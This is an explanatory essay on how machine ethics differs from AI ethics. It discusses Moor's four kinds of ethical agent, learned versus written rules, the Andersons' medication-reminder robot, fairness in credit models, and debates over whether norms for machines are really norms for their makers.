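# Machine Ethics and AI Ethics: How They Differ, and What Opaque Learned Systems Change

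## What are machine ethics and AI ethics?

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines whose own behaviour is ethical. AI ethics, in its narrower sense, is the ethics of what people do when they build, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). For a care robot in an old woman's flat, a machine ethicist might ask how the robot should decide whether to tell her doctor that she has skipped her medicine. Someone in AI ethics might ask who may see the data the robot records, and who is responsible for the harm if it decides wrongly. The two fields have different founding texts, although some of the same people contributed to both.

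### Where "machine ethics" came from

The term "machine ethics" seems to go back to *A Question of Responsibility*, an article in *AI Magazine* (Waldrop, 1987). It began with Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who in 1940 grew tired of stories about robots that destroy their makers. Asimov gave his own robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Waldrop argued that real intelligent machines will also embody values and assumptions, whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values explicitly and perhaps needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He thought a program that works through a hierarchy of goals could hold ethical goals too, though the hard part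 would be defining the ethical concepts precisely.

Machine ethics got an organised start as a field in November 2005, when AAAI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on it in Arlington, Virginia, chaired by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. The organisers wrote on the symposium's AAAI page that earlier work on technology and ethics had mostly dealt with whether people used technology responsibly, and that a few authors had asked how people ought to treat machines. In all of that work only humans did any ethical reasoning, and the organisers wanted at least some machines to do it as well.

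The papers on the AAAI contents list range from a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, the "Utilibot", to a discussion of Asimov's laws. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) mentions a way of mechanising deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), a tool for analysing rules through cases, and a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, a researcher whose paper the organisers had rejected complained that every paper on implementation except the neural network one used logic. A rejected researcher may not be impartial, and Allen and colleagues list a second system that learned, based on duties that other duties can outweigh. Still, the complaint is a fair indication that early work in the field concentrated on logic.

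In 2007, two of the chairs, the Andersons, gave what became the standard definition of machine ethics. They wrote that computer ethics has traditionally dealt with ethical issues in humans' use of machines, while machine ethics aims to ensure that machines' behaviour toward human users, and perhaps other machines, is ethically acceptable. They also set a more demanding goal, which was to create a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle or set of principles when it chooses among possible actions, and that can cite the principle to justify its choice.

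Allen and colleagues drew the same line between the fields and argued that educating engineers would not be enough. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, with different teams building different components, and no person or group may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. If its makers can't foresee what it will do, they can't settle every ethical question in advance, so the machine needs some capacity to assess its own options. Their example was the driverless train, already common at airports.

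### How "AI ethics" grew out of computer ethics

Computer ethics began as the ethics of a profession. When industry and public administration took up data processing in the 1960s, it raised old worries about privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. The Association for Computing Machinery, a US society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, traces the name "computer ethics" to a 1978 paper by Deborah Johnson on teaching engineering students. Other historians credit Walter Maner, who in 1980 applied the name to ethical problems that computer technology aggravates, transforms or creates. In 1985 Johnson published the first textbook, and the philosopher James Moor published an essay, "What is Computer Ethics?" These remain the discipline's two most cited works. Müller calls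 the ethics of AI a quite recent field and dates its first conference to 2012.

Most people now associate AI ethics with the wave of published principles that began around 2016. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), compared a set of these documents, including a 2016 text from the engineers' association IEEE, Google's and OpenAI's principles of 2018 and Microsoft's of 2019. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, transparency in 15, and certification of AI products in only 4. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena analysed a larger set of 84 documents in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gave a figure of more than 600 documents, but that figure includes policy recommendations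 and strategy reports as well as ethics guidelines, so it can't be compared with the 84 to calculate a growth rate.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2021) covers the usual problems in AI ethics, which are fairly concrete. Privacy is a problem because firms collect and trade data about people who cannot tell who holds what. The same data makes manipulation easier, since a seller or political campaign with enough of it can pick the message most likely to work on a particular person. Bias often enters through historical records. In early 2017, Amazon dropped a system for screening job applicants. It discriminated against women, presumably because the company's own past hiring had done so. Opacity is a problem because people who are refused bail or a credit card by an automated system often have no way to learn how it reached that output.

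Accountability is the concern that existing law addresses most. When a car crashes, the maker is responsible for its technical safety, the driver for the driving and the mechanic for the maintenance. Some philosophers fear that an autonomous weapon would leave a "responsibility gap", a killing for which neither a human nor the machine is responsible. Müller is less worried about this than many, because people don't assume that someone is responsible for every event. He suspects that the real issue is how to distribute the risk. He is also wary of the boom in ethics principles, because "ethical" can become a public-relations label, as "green" did.

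All these concerns are about human conduct, specifically what firms, officials and engineers may do with AI. Many authors, however, use "AI ethics" more broadly. Hagendorff includes research on putting ethical principles into the decision routines of autonomous machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists machine ethics first among the field's main debates, alongside machine bias and opacity. Müller remarks that it is often unclear whether machine ethics is meant to be part of AI ethics or all of it. From here on, this report uses "AI ethics" only in the narrow sense, for the ethics of what people do when they build, use and govern AI, and "the ethics of AI" for the umbrella field that includes both AI ethics and machine ethics.

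The term "robot ethics" is even more confusing because sources use it in nearly opposite senses. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) treats it as another name for machine ethics, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to how people design, construct and use robots.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor, who helped found computer ethics, later developed the best-known classification in machine ethics. He first published it in 2006, and the version in his 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* is the easiest to follow. The classification sorts agents by what produces the good or bad they do.

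An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders in Qatar. The class is so broad that the roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), includes a kitchen knife in it.

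An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, is designed to hand out the right amount of money, check the customer's balance and often cap the daily withdrawal. It contains no representation of honesty or theft, but its designers considered both and made it behave accordingly, which Moor describes as a kind of built-in virtue. Winfield's example is the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food. Conversely, a computer that a virus has configured to send spam is an implicit unethical agent.

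An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and works out from them what to do. It can handle a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when two principles conflict. Moor says that such a machine acts from ethics, not merely according to ethics. He argues that it would not need consciousness or free will to do this. A chess computer has neither, but it plays well because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. An ethical reasoner might do the same with facts about needs and harms. Moor's example is a machine that distributes aid after a hurricane and decides whom to help first. Asimov's robots would also be explicit ethical agents, because they consult their three laws before they act.

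A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality (its thoughts are about things) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor left open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. He advised the field to aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too ambitious a target for the time being and implicit agents were too modest.

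Moor recognised that the borders between these classes are not sharp. In 2007 he wrote that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. This definition would include a machine that gives answers that seem principled, even if nobody has found a principle inside it. In 2009 Moor still regarded sophisticated explicit ethical robots as science fiction, but six years later Winfield said his laboratory had one. His robot simulated the consequences of each possible next action and selected one using fixed rules for minimising harm. Winfield considered this reasoning about ethics, but he also called the robot an "ethical zombie" because it could neither choose how to behave nor justify a decision afterwards.

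Authors disagree just as much about the phrase "artificial moral agent", a machine said to make moral decisions and act on them. Allen and colleagues consider it enough, as an engineering goal, for the machine to act as if it were a moral agent. Müller describes a stronger sense, in which such an agent would have rights and responsibilities. The classification is still used despite this disagreement, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

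### Written rules and learned parameters

Moor did not much mind how an explicit agent acquired its ethics. He thought programmers might write a large script that selects and processes the relevant information, or they might train a neural network. For current AI, the choice between these two methods matters a great deal, and a small example shows why.

Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Why Machine Ethics?*, once drove from Texas to California and didn't try one of his credit cards until he had nearly reached the Pacific. The card company's computer registered a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no purchases along the way, and flagged the account. Allen could not buy fuel until he phoned the company and explained the trip to a person.

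A programmer could write such a check as a rule: if the purchase is more than 1,000 miles from home and the card has bought nothing along the way, decline it. Anyone able to read the program can find that line, see why Allen got no fuel, and change the number. The company could instead gather several million past purchases, each with a note of whether it turned out to be fraud, and fit a formula to them. In the simplest case the formula multiplies each fact about a purchase by a weight and adds up the results:

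score = w₁ × distance from home + w₂ × amount + w₃ × days since last purchase + …

The system declines the card if the score is above some threshold. A training program sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the resulting scores with the known outcomes and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights are the system's *parameters*, and a *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. People still write the code that does the fitting, but not the rules by which the finished system behaves.

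With three weights, a person can see how much each factor counts. A neural network feeds the results of many such weighted sums into further sums, layer after layer, with a simple non-linear step in between. The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents have billions of parameters or more, and nobody could learn from reading them one at a time what the model will do when a user asks for help with a lie.

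Developers usually make a language model in two stages, of which the first, *pretraining*, is by far the larger. The model receives an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word or piece of a word). The penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the text reads "the thief gave the money back" and the model gave "back" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; once training has raised that probability to 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Repeated over trillions of words, these small corrections produce a model that can continue almost any kind of text, including arguments about right and wrong, threats and swindles. The procedure favours decent continuations over nasty ones only to the extent that they occur more often in the text.

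*Fine-tuning* is further training of the same parameters on a much smaller body of material chosen by developers. They may use example answers written by people, or pairs of answers with a judgement about which is better, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Developers do most of their work on a model's manners and ethics at this stage. They may well write down principles and use them to produce or grade the examples. These principles affect the model only through the changes that training makes to its parameters. They do not become lines of code that the model must execute, as the cash machine executes its withdrawal limit.

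A system is *opaque* when people cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Müller distinguishes systems that are opaque only to the people they affect from those that are also opaque to experts. Even a simple written rule can be opaque to the person it affects, for example if a bank keeps the rule secret. Machine learning systems are typically opaque to experts as well, who do not know how the system identified a pattern or even what the pattern is. This second kind of opacity is harder to remedy, because a developer can publish every parameter of a model and readers may still not understand why it answered as it did.

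*Uncurated* data is training data that developers gather in bulk, without selecting or checking each item. Most pretraining text is uncurated. Developers run automatic filters over it, for example to remove duplicates or obvious junk, but there is too much for anyone to read in full. Fine-tuning datasets are usually smaller and more carefully curated. A system can be opaque without being trained on uncurated data, and the reverse is also possible. A network that learned only from cases a panel of ethicists had approved one by one could still be opaque, while the three-weight formula for credit cards is readable even if nobody checked the purchase records behind it.

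## Do the two fields have different objects of concern?

The usual view is that machine ethics concerns how machines behave, while AI ethics concerns how people behave. Authors who hold this view draw the line in slightly different places, and these differences matter when a system involves both kinds of behavior.

### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited in 2011, Anderson and Anderson returned to their 2007 contrast between ethics for machines and ethics for the people who use them. Ethics for users is a branch of applied human ethics. It treats a machine as a tool, and people are always responsible for making sure that nobody uses it unethically. In ethics for machines, people give the machine ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving dilemmas, and the machine then makes its own ethical decisions.

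Their practical reason for the contrast was autonomy, by which they meant only that a machine can do much of its work without a human stepping in. A Roomba, for example, finds its own way around a room, while a person has to steer an ordinary vacuum cleaner. An owner who had to approve every turn the Roomba made would save little effort. Likewise, if people had to supervise every ethical choice a machine made, they would lose the benefit of handing the job over, so the machine itself needs an ethic.

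Their example was a simple mobile robot, then in production, that did little more than set and give reminders. In a demonstration video, it asks the woman in its care whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and lectures her on how important the medicine is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. The robot promises to tell her when her favourite show and "the game" are on. When the show starts, it tells her, but she has company and sends it away. It replies, "You don't love me anymore," and slinks off, to the delight of her guests.

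Anderson and Anderson objected to all of this. The lecture shows little respect for a competent adult, the watching seems to violate her privacy, and the robot may not be able to tell when a more important duty should override a promise. The parting joke suggests that the robot is capable of a loving relationship, which it isn't, and its intended users are vulnerable people. They took the video as evidence that work on the ethics of autonomous machines was overdue. But the complaint about privacy isn't really about the robot's decisions. Somebody gave the relative access to the camera, and better reasoning about reminders would not establish whether the woman had agreed to it. Each scene raises different questions for the two fields:

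| Scene | Questions in machine ethics | Questions in AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| The pillbox and the lecture | Should the robot remind her again, argue with her, or accept her refusal? | Who decided that a robot should check on her, and could she have said no? |
| The relative watching | Should the robot tell her that someone is watching? | May the family watch, and who else can see the recordings? |
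| The promise about the show | When may the robot break a promise, for example to fetch help? | What does the maker owe her if the robot can't do what the advertising said? |
| "You don't love me anymore" | Should the robot say things that suggest it has feelings? | May a company sell a machine that plays on an old person's affections? |

Both columns concern the same robot, and sometimes nearly the same wrong. Müller, for instance, discusses robots that pretend to care among the problems with how humans use AI. He thinks the pretence is deceptive, and so a problem unless a large enough benefit outweighs it, but he wonders whether feeling cared for by a machine might sometimes be progress. The Andersons reached a similar worry from the other column by looking at what the robot said.

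### Subjects, objects and branches

Müller drew the general contrast between AI systems as *objects*, when ethics is about tools that people make and use, and as *subjects*, when ethics is for the systems themselves. A "subject" here is whatever is meant to follow the norm, and it need not have experiences. He placed privacy, manipulation and bias on the object side and machine ethics on the subject side, although he doubted that machine ethics is a consistent notion. The object side includes design, and Müller asked for responsible design as well as responsible use because the design of a device makes some uses easier and so more frequent. An engineer who leaves a warning light off the robot's camera has made a mistake on the object side, even though the mistake is inside the machine.

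Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, their 2019 introduction to a journal issue on the subject, divided the field into two branches. By far the larger branch, which they called AI ethics or robot ethics, concerns how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave to minimise the harm from poor design, inappropriate application or misuse. In the smaller branch, machine ethics, philosophers ask whether a machine could be ethical and which ethics should determine its behaviour, and engineers try to build an ethical machine. But Winfield and colleagues also gave these philosophers the question of whether society should delegate moral responsibility to its machines. That question is about what people should do, so by their definitions it should belong to the larger branch.

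The oddity arises because "machine ethics" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it concerns the moral standards that people should implement in artificial moral agents, such as whether an agent should add up benefits and harms or obey strict duties, and whether it should reason from principles or from earlier cases. In the wide sense, it also covers the moral consequences of having such agents, including whether they are a good thing, whether there are decisions that people should never hand over to them, and whether people's own moral lives would change if these machines were everywhere. For the reminder robot, the narrow question is how much weight a refusal should have against a risk to health, and the wide question is whether a machine should weigh the two at all. Only the narrow sense clearly separates machine ethics from AI ethics, because the wide sense groups questions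 by topic, regardless of who has to act on the answers.

A two-way division also leaves out how people and robots should treat each other. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) distinguished this question from how people act ethically through robots and how robots might themselves act ethically. Whether the woman may be rude to her robot belongs to the omitted category, because it concerns human conduct but the possible victim is the machine. Asaro regarded all three as aspects of one issue, the distribution of moral responsibility among people and machines.

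### What exactly is different?

Someone who says the fields have different objects may mean that their norms are meant for different parties, that different parties make the decisions, that different things have to change when something goes wrong, or that the work needs different skills.

One way to distinguish the fields is by whom a norm addresses. Müller relies on this, since his subjects are the systems that ethics is "for", and so do Winfield and colleagues, whose branches differ in whose behaviour is in question. "Don't lecture a competent adult" seems to address the robot, and "don't watch her without her consent" addresses the relative. However, a robot can't accept a norm as a relative can. *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* (Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar, 2020) accepts the two branches and places itself in machine ethics, but holds that moral terms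 apply to machines only by analogy. On this view, people who call a machine's choice wrong either have some human in mind, such as its owner or programmer, or are treating the machine as a person, and the norm about lecturing tells the maker how to build the robot. That norm is still about the robot's conduct, so one can keep the distinction by asking whose conduct a norm describes, even if only people can obey it.

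Who makes the decision matters most to the Andersons, who separate machine ethics from ethics for users by the machine's "own ethical decision making." Winfield and colleagues also use this criterion when they define their subject as machines that respond to input without direct human control. They add that a person usually supervises such a machine, but that it fits the definition if it makes the low-level decisions.

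A robot that the Andersons programmed shows how people and machines can share a decision. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind a patient to take a medication. The robot balances three duties: making sure the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing the harm of missing it, and respecting the patient's autonomy. A learning program derived a principle by generalising from cases in which people had judged what was right. Under this principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it takes for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The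 robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty as time passes. It reminds the patient when the principle favours a reminder, and emails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

The robot decides to send the email at twenty past eleven, but the doctor decided how dangerous a missed dose is, and the people who judged the training cases decided how to weigh that danger against a patient's right to refuse. If the doctor exaggerates the danger of skipping a vitamin pill, the robot will report the patient too soon, even though nothing is wrong with its principle. Asaro adds that a choice can have moral weight no matter what makes it, even dice. The robot's choice is therefore a reason to examine how it decides, but it doesn't make the robot responsible for the result.

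One way to separate the two fields is by what people change when something goes wrong. If the robot lectures its user, engineers can change its principle, its training cases or its software. If a relative watches her without her knowledge, the family or the company has to change who has access. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) comes closest to sorting the field this way. Its "ethics and AI" compares a system's tasks and goals with society's existing norms, without examining the system's inner workings. "Ethics in AI" changes the system's data, training procedure or resulting model. "Ethics of AI" studies how a system and the practices around it shape each other.

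Some faults have remedies both inside and outside the program. Ratti describes a widely used program that estimated patients' health risks and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. It used past health spending as a stand-in for need, but people with poor access to care spend less however ill they are. Engineers could correct the program by using a better measure of illness, but improving access to care would require changes outside it.

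The skills the work needs are the weakest basis for distinguishing the two fields, because a philosopher and an engineer might work together on both the robot's principle and its privacy settings. None of these authors defines a field by its skills, though Ratti uses them to tell his three kinds apart. Anderson and Anderson wanted a dialogue in which ethicists would have to accept that a program leaves no room for vagueness, and AI researchers that ethics is a long-studied discipline that goes far beyond a layperson's intuitions. According to Ratti, comparing a system's goals with society's norms takes little technical expertise, but building those norms into the system requires knowing how engineers construct it, and often how companies work, because colleagues may resist a constraint that reduces profit.

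### A test for independence

If the two fields have different objects of concern, it should be possible for the machine to behave well while people behave badly, and the other way round. Two invented cases about the reminder robot test this.

In the first, a company runs a block of flats for older people and puts a robot in each one. The robots remind a resident once or twice to take her pills, accept her refusal if she understands what she is refusing, and call a nurse only when the missed dose is dangerous. But the company has made the robot a condition of the lease. It also sells the records of missed doses to an insurer, which raises the premiums of residents who skip their pills. This arrangement would be unjust even if engineers examined every decision the robots had made and found nothing to correct.

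One objection is that a truly ethical robot would refuse to keep those records. The natural reply is that the robot doesn't know what happens to them, and a nurse who keeps honest notes does nothing wrong if her employer secretly sells them. But if the robot could read the company's contracts and warn the residents, its silence would be part of its conduct, and one could fault it for that. The more a machine takes in about its situation, the more of its deployment it ought to respond to, and the harder it is to separate its conduct from the deployment.

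In the other case, a public health service offers the robot to people who want it, and they can return it at any time. The recordings stay in the flat, a regulator has approved the device, a nurse answers its calls, and the manufacturer is liable for any harm. One resident takes a vitamin and a heart drug. The robot treats all refusals alike, so it pesters her about the vitamin every ten minutes, and it waits as long to call the nurse when she refuses the heart drug as when she refuses the vitamin. The robot decides badly even though the people involved have obeyed the law and taken reasonable care.

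One objection is that a well-governed service would have found the fault. Perhaps it would have in time, but careful testers can miss a fault, and these may have tried only patients who take a single medicine. A hospital can also hire carefully and still have a doctor who makes a bad decision. But a service that ignored complaints about the robot for a year would not count as well governed. The second case can therefore last only until people learn of the machine's bad conduct, because leaving it in use after that is bad conduct on their part.

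Ratti makes a similar distinction between bad outputs and bad goals. A system that processes mortgage applications may have an acceptable goal and still exclude people on unlawful grounds. Some uses of face recognition that the European Union's AI Act prohibits have a bad goal, even if every match is correct.

So either kind of conduct can go wrong alone, but judging the machine still requires knowing where people have put it. The Andersons' robot is built on the assumption that the patient is a competent adult. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* reports on research into robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what normally comes with age, which affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Some of these people can make decisions about their medicine well. Others may refuse a pill because they wrongly believe they have already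 taken it. Whoever gives the robot to a patient of that kind changes what counts as good conduct for it, even with the same software, because the assumption behind its principle is false for her and respecting her refusal may be a mistake.

### A cash machine, an adviser and a credit model

A cash machine has almost no discretion, but Anderson and Anderson found several ethical concerns in it. It should be very hard for anyone except the customer to get the customer's money. If someone does, there should be a way to limit the harm to the customer and the bank, and the machine should protect the customer's privacy while remaining easy to use. Designers can address these concerns in advance because they can foresee every action the machine might perform.

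A machine whose designers settled every case in advance fits machine ethics in two respects. The norms describe the machine's conduct, and engineers would respond to a fault by changing the machine. But it doesn't fit on the question of who decides, because the designers have already done so. Researchers therefore treat such implicit ethical agents differently. Winfield and colleagues include them in their subject, while Susan Leigh Anderson, whose position Anderson and Anderson summarise, makes only explicit agents the ultimate goal of the field.

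An ethics adviser is the reverse case, since it reasons about ethics but decides nothing. Anderson thought it prudent to build one before building machines that act alone. Her reasons were partly practical, but she also made a more philosophical argument. When a machine acts on moral principles, its calculation of what to do depends on whether harm to the machine itself matters. An adviser that tells people how to treat other people can leave that question aside. Some other contributors to the same book wanted only an adviser, because they were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

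Suppose that the reminder robot's program runs on a nurse's tablet. It uses the same principle and the same figures from the doctor and calculates the same result, but now it displays "notify the doctor" and the nurse taps yes or no. The norm describes the nurse's conduct, and she makes the decision. By those two measures, the program has moved out of machine ethics, though its ethical reasoning hasn't changed. If she gets two hundred such messages in a shift and taps yes to all of them, it has in effect moved back. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues worry about this kind of change. They argue that designers can build AI systems that leave moral control with humans, but also ones that obstruct or replace it. Whether the tablet counts as an adviser therefore depends partly on how much time the nurse has to consider each message.

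Language models make the question of machine moral advisers a practical one. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, notes that many people think these models can sometimes give efficient moral advice on everyday questions, though he denies that they are capable of moral reasoning. His terms can confuse readers, because he uses "AI ethics" for the guidelines and constraints built into AI systems, a subject that most writers cited above call machine ethics. He regards these as an extension of the designers' ethics and contrasts them with "AI's own ethics", which a system would have only if it derived moral principles for itself, intended to act on them and could revise them. By that standard, the Andersons' robot has no ethics of its own, because people judged its training cases and its principle stays fixed.

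The hardest of the three to place is a credit model whose developers train it to be fair. Instead of having the training program reduce only the error in the model's predictions of who will repay, the developers can have it minimise this:

prediction error + λ × |approval rate in group A − approval rate in group B|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, and the developers choose the number λ (lambda). At λ = 0, the program ignores the gap between the groups. As λ rises, the program allows more prediction error to reduce the gap. In practice, developers replace the approval rates with a smoother quantity that is easier to optimise. Fairness has affected every loan the finished model approves, even though the model has no representation of fairness that it could use in making or explaining a decision.

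Ratti counts this sort of work as "ethics in AI", one of his kinds of AI ethics. It would also count as machine ethics, at least for those who include implicit agents, because its purpose is to make a machine's own decisions fairer. But "fairer" has several meanings, so two incompatible policies can each have a claim to be fair. Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two groups, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and a model predicts this perfectly. If it approves everyone who would repay, the approval rates are 60% and 40%. If it has to approve 50 from each group, it turns away 10 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 10 in group B who will not.

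The same kind of disagreement lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants, and in the dispute with the program's maker, one side accused the other of using the wrong notion of fairness. Müller points out that technical fixes for bias need a mathematical notion of fairness, which is hard to find. An engineer can measure whether the credit model's approval rates are as close as the developers intended. But further training cannot answer questions about the bank's conduct, namely whether it should have aimed for equal approval rates and whether it may record which group each applicant belongs to in order to achieve them.

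## Is the difference only one of emphasis?

Behind every machine described so far are people who could have made it behave differently. A doctor supplies the figures that the Andersons' robot uses, and developers choose the λ in the credit model. A critic can therefore argue that machine ethics has no object of its own, and is just AI ethics with more attention to the product. The argument goes like this:

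1. A machine does only what people have made it do.
2. A norm binds only those whom others can hold responsible for breaking it.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So every norm "for a machine" is really a norm for the people who make or use it.

The two premises about responsibility show only that no norm binds the machine. To show that norms bind its makers instead, the critic also needs the premise about what people made the machine do. Anyone who accepts the first two but rejects this one must conclude that the norms bind nobody, which is roughly the worry behind the phrase "responsibility gap".

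### Does a machine do only what people made it do?

Deborah Johnson defended a careful version of this idea in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). In her view, a moral agent intends what it does and acts for reasons that come from its own mental states, such as beliefs and desires. A computer can move things and hurt people, but it intends nothing. She still considered computer systems part of the moral world rather than morally neutral, because designers build purposes into them and users bring their own, but they belong to it only as part of what people do with them.

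The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was blunter in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), whose title was meant to deny that robots are persons. People design, own and operate robots, and they determine a robot's goals either directly or by choosing how it acquires its intelligence. Bryson feared that treating robots as persons would misplace responsibility. In later work she added that even if engineers could build a machine with a real claim to moral agency, they would have no obligation to build it and would do better not to.

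The difficulty is that "made" has a strong sense and a weak one. The card company's programmer made the computer decline Colin Allen's card in the strong sense, because she chose the 1,000-mile rule and could read it. The developers of a large neural network make it decline a card only in the sense that it wouldn't have done so without their data and training program. Nobody chose that refusal or wrote a rule that entails it. Bryson's phrase about how a robot acquires its intelligence covers this case only in the weak, causal sense of "made". But causing a refusal isn't enough to make someone answerable for it, since the company that supplies the electricity is also a cause.

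Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins asked in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) why anyone should build machines that make moral decisions. They argued that nobody should develop these machines further for sale until machine ethicists have given good reasons for building them. They distinguished a machine that is only in a morally charged situation from one to which people have delegated a moral role. Corti, a program used on telephone calls, is an example of the first kind. It advises a human on the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. A life may depend on its advice, but the human decides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought that machine ethicists' views implied that the machine will inevitably take over that decision too.

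*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight authors, who don't agree with one another. The Andersons denied the commitment, writing that there may be cases in which people should keep the decision, for instance when the ethics is in dispute. Their earlier claim of inevitability was about the need for machine ethics, given that people are already building machines whose actions matter ethically. Ben Byford pointed out that in many settings no human can react in time, and that passengers in a self-driving car may not stay alert enough to take over.

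In the most useful reply, Fabio Fossa argued that whether a machine gets a moral role depends on its task and isn't a separate choice for its makers. If a task requires some moral agency when a person does it, automating the task means handing over that part as well. For example, a nurse who reminds patients to take their pills has to judge when to stop insisting. If a robot does the reminding, something has to determine when it stops, even if that is only a timer.

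A timer would satisfy Fossa's point without any moral reasoning by the robot, so he hasn't shown that anyone needs an explicit ethical agent. Adam Poulsen accepted that some machines don't need to reason about ethics. He thought a surgical robot needs only safe design, because ethical deliberation during an operation might injure the patient. He wanted care robots to reason about their users' values, but only within situations fixed in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had compared care robots with therapy dogs, which do good work without anyone asking for a "moral dog". Poulsen answered that a dog that understood the residents' values would be better, though the idea is outlandish.

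### Acting rightly and being responsible

The Andersons accept that nobody can hold a robot responsible, but they reject the conclusion. Their 2007 article had already separated doing the right thing from being responsible for it. Responsibility may require free will and intentions, but people can judge whether an act was right without settling whether the agent had either. In their part of Poulsen and colleagues, they add that they are glad machines can't be full ethical agents. They don't want a machine that is able to act unethically, and they want its designers and builders to take the blame if it behaves badly. They therefore agree with Johnson and Bryson about who is to blame, but disagree with them about whether a moral standard needs somebody to blame.

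A calculator that gives 54 for 7 × 8 is wrong, but nobody blames it. The critic will reply that this example doesn't prove enough, because a wrong sum breaks no duty. If a moral norm does more than classify outputs as right or wrong, the critic argues, it must require something of someone, and the maker is the only candidate. The critic therefore rewrites "The robot ought to respect a competent patient's refusal" as "the makers ought to take reasonable care that the robot respects a competent patient's refusal".

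These two norms are not equivalent, because one can be broken without the other. The robot that waited too long to call a nurse about a missed heart drug failed its standard, although its makers had taken reasonable care. The critic could make the norms equivalent by replacing "take reasonable care" with a requirement that the makers succeed every time. But then the makers would break their norm whenever the robot went wrong in a way they could not have prevented, which is hard to reconcile with the critic's own view that norms go with responsibility.

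The translated norm also contains the original. Before the makers can ensure that the robot respects a competent refusal, someone has to work out what counts as competent and how much danger outweighs a refusal. Likewise, telling parents to raise honest children doesn't settle what honesty requires of a child whose grandmother asks if he likes her gift. The critic is right that people answer for what today's machines do, but the question of what the machines should do still needs its own answer, even if we label it part of the ethics of engineers.

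Two of the replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins fit the critic's picture even less well. Alan Winfield asks whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, rather than telling makers what to make, and he is sceptical about using the resulting machines in the real world. Alejandro Rosas rejects the premise that nobody can hold a machine responsible, at least for future machines. He expects AI that can learn any domain of facts, including social ones, to have the status of a person and to need moral knowledge, but he would not allow it the human freedom to set morality aside out of self-interest. Whether Rosas is right depends on what makes something a person, and general ability may not be enough.

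Müller is sceptical for a different reason. On a weak reading of machine ethics, a machine can "have an ethics" without reflecting, or even without acting, and most people wouldn't call that having an ethics. On a strong reading, which requires real moral agents, he suspects that the field has nothing to study yet. He also thinks some writers are wrong to infer that we need an ethics for machines just because machines act in ethically relevant ways. If that only means that machines can hurt someone, it is also true of a falling roof tile.

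This is a serious objection to anyone who claims that a machine has an ethics of its own. It is weaker against the definition of machine ethics used here, which is the study of how machines should behave and how to build machines that behave that way. For this definition to apply, a machine needs enough different options for it to matter which one it takes. Unlike the roof tile, the reminder robot has such options. The boundary is vague, and a cash machine is somewhere near it, but many workable fields have vague boundaries.

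### The responsibility gap

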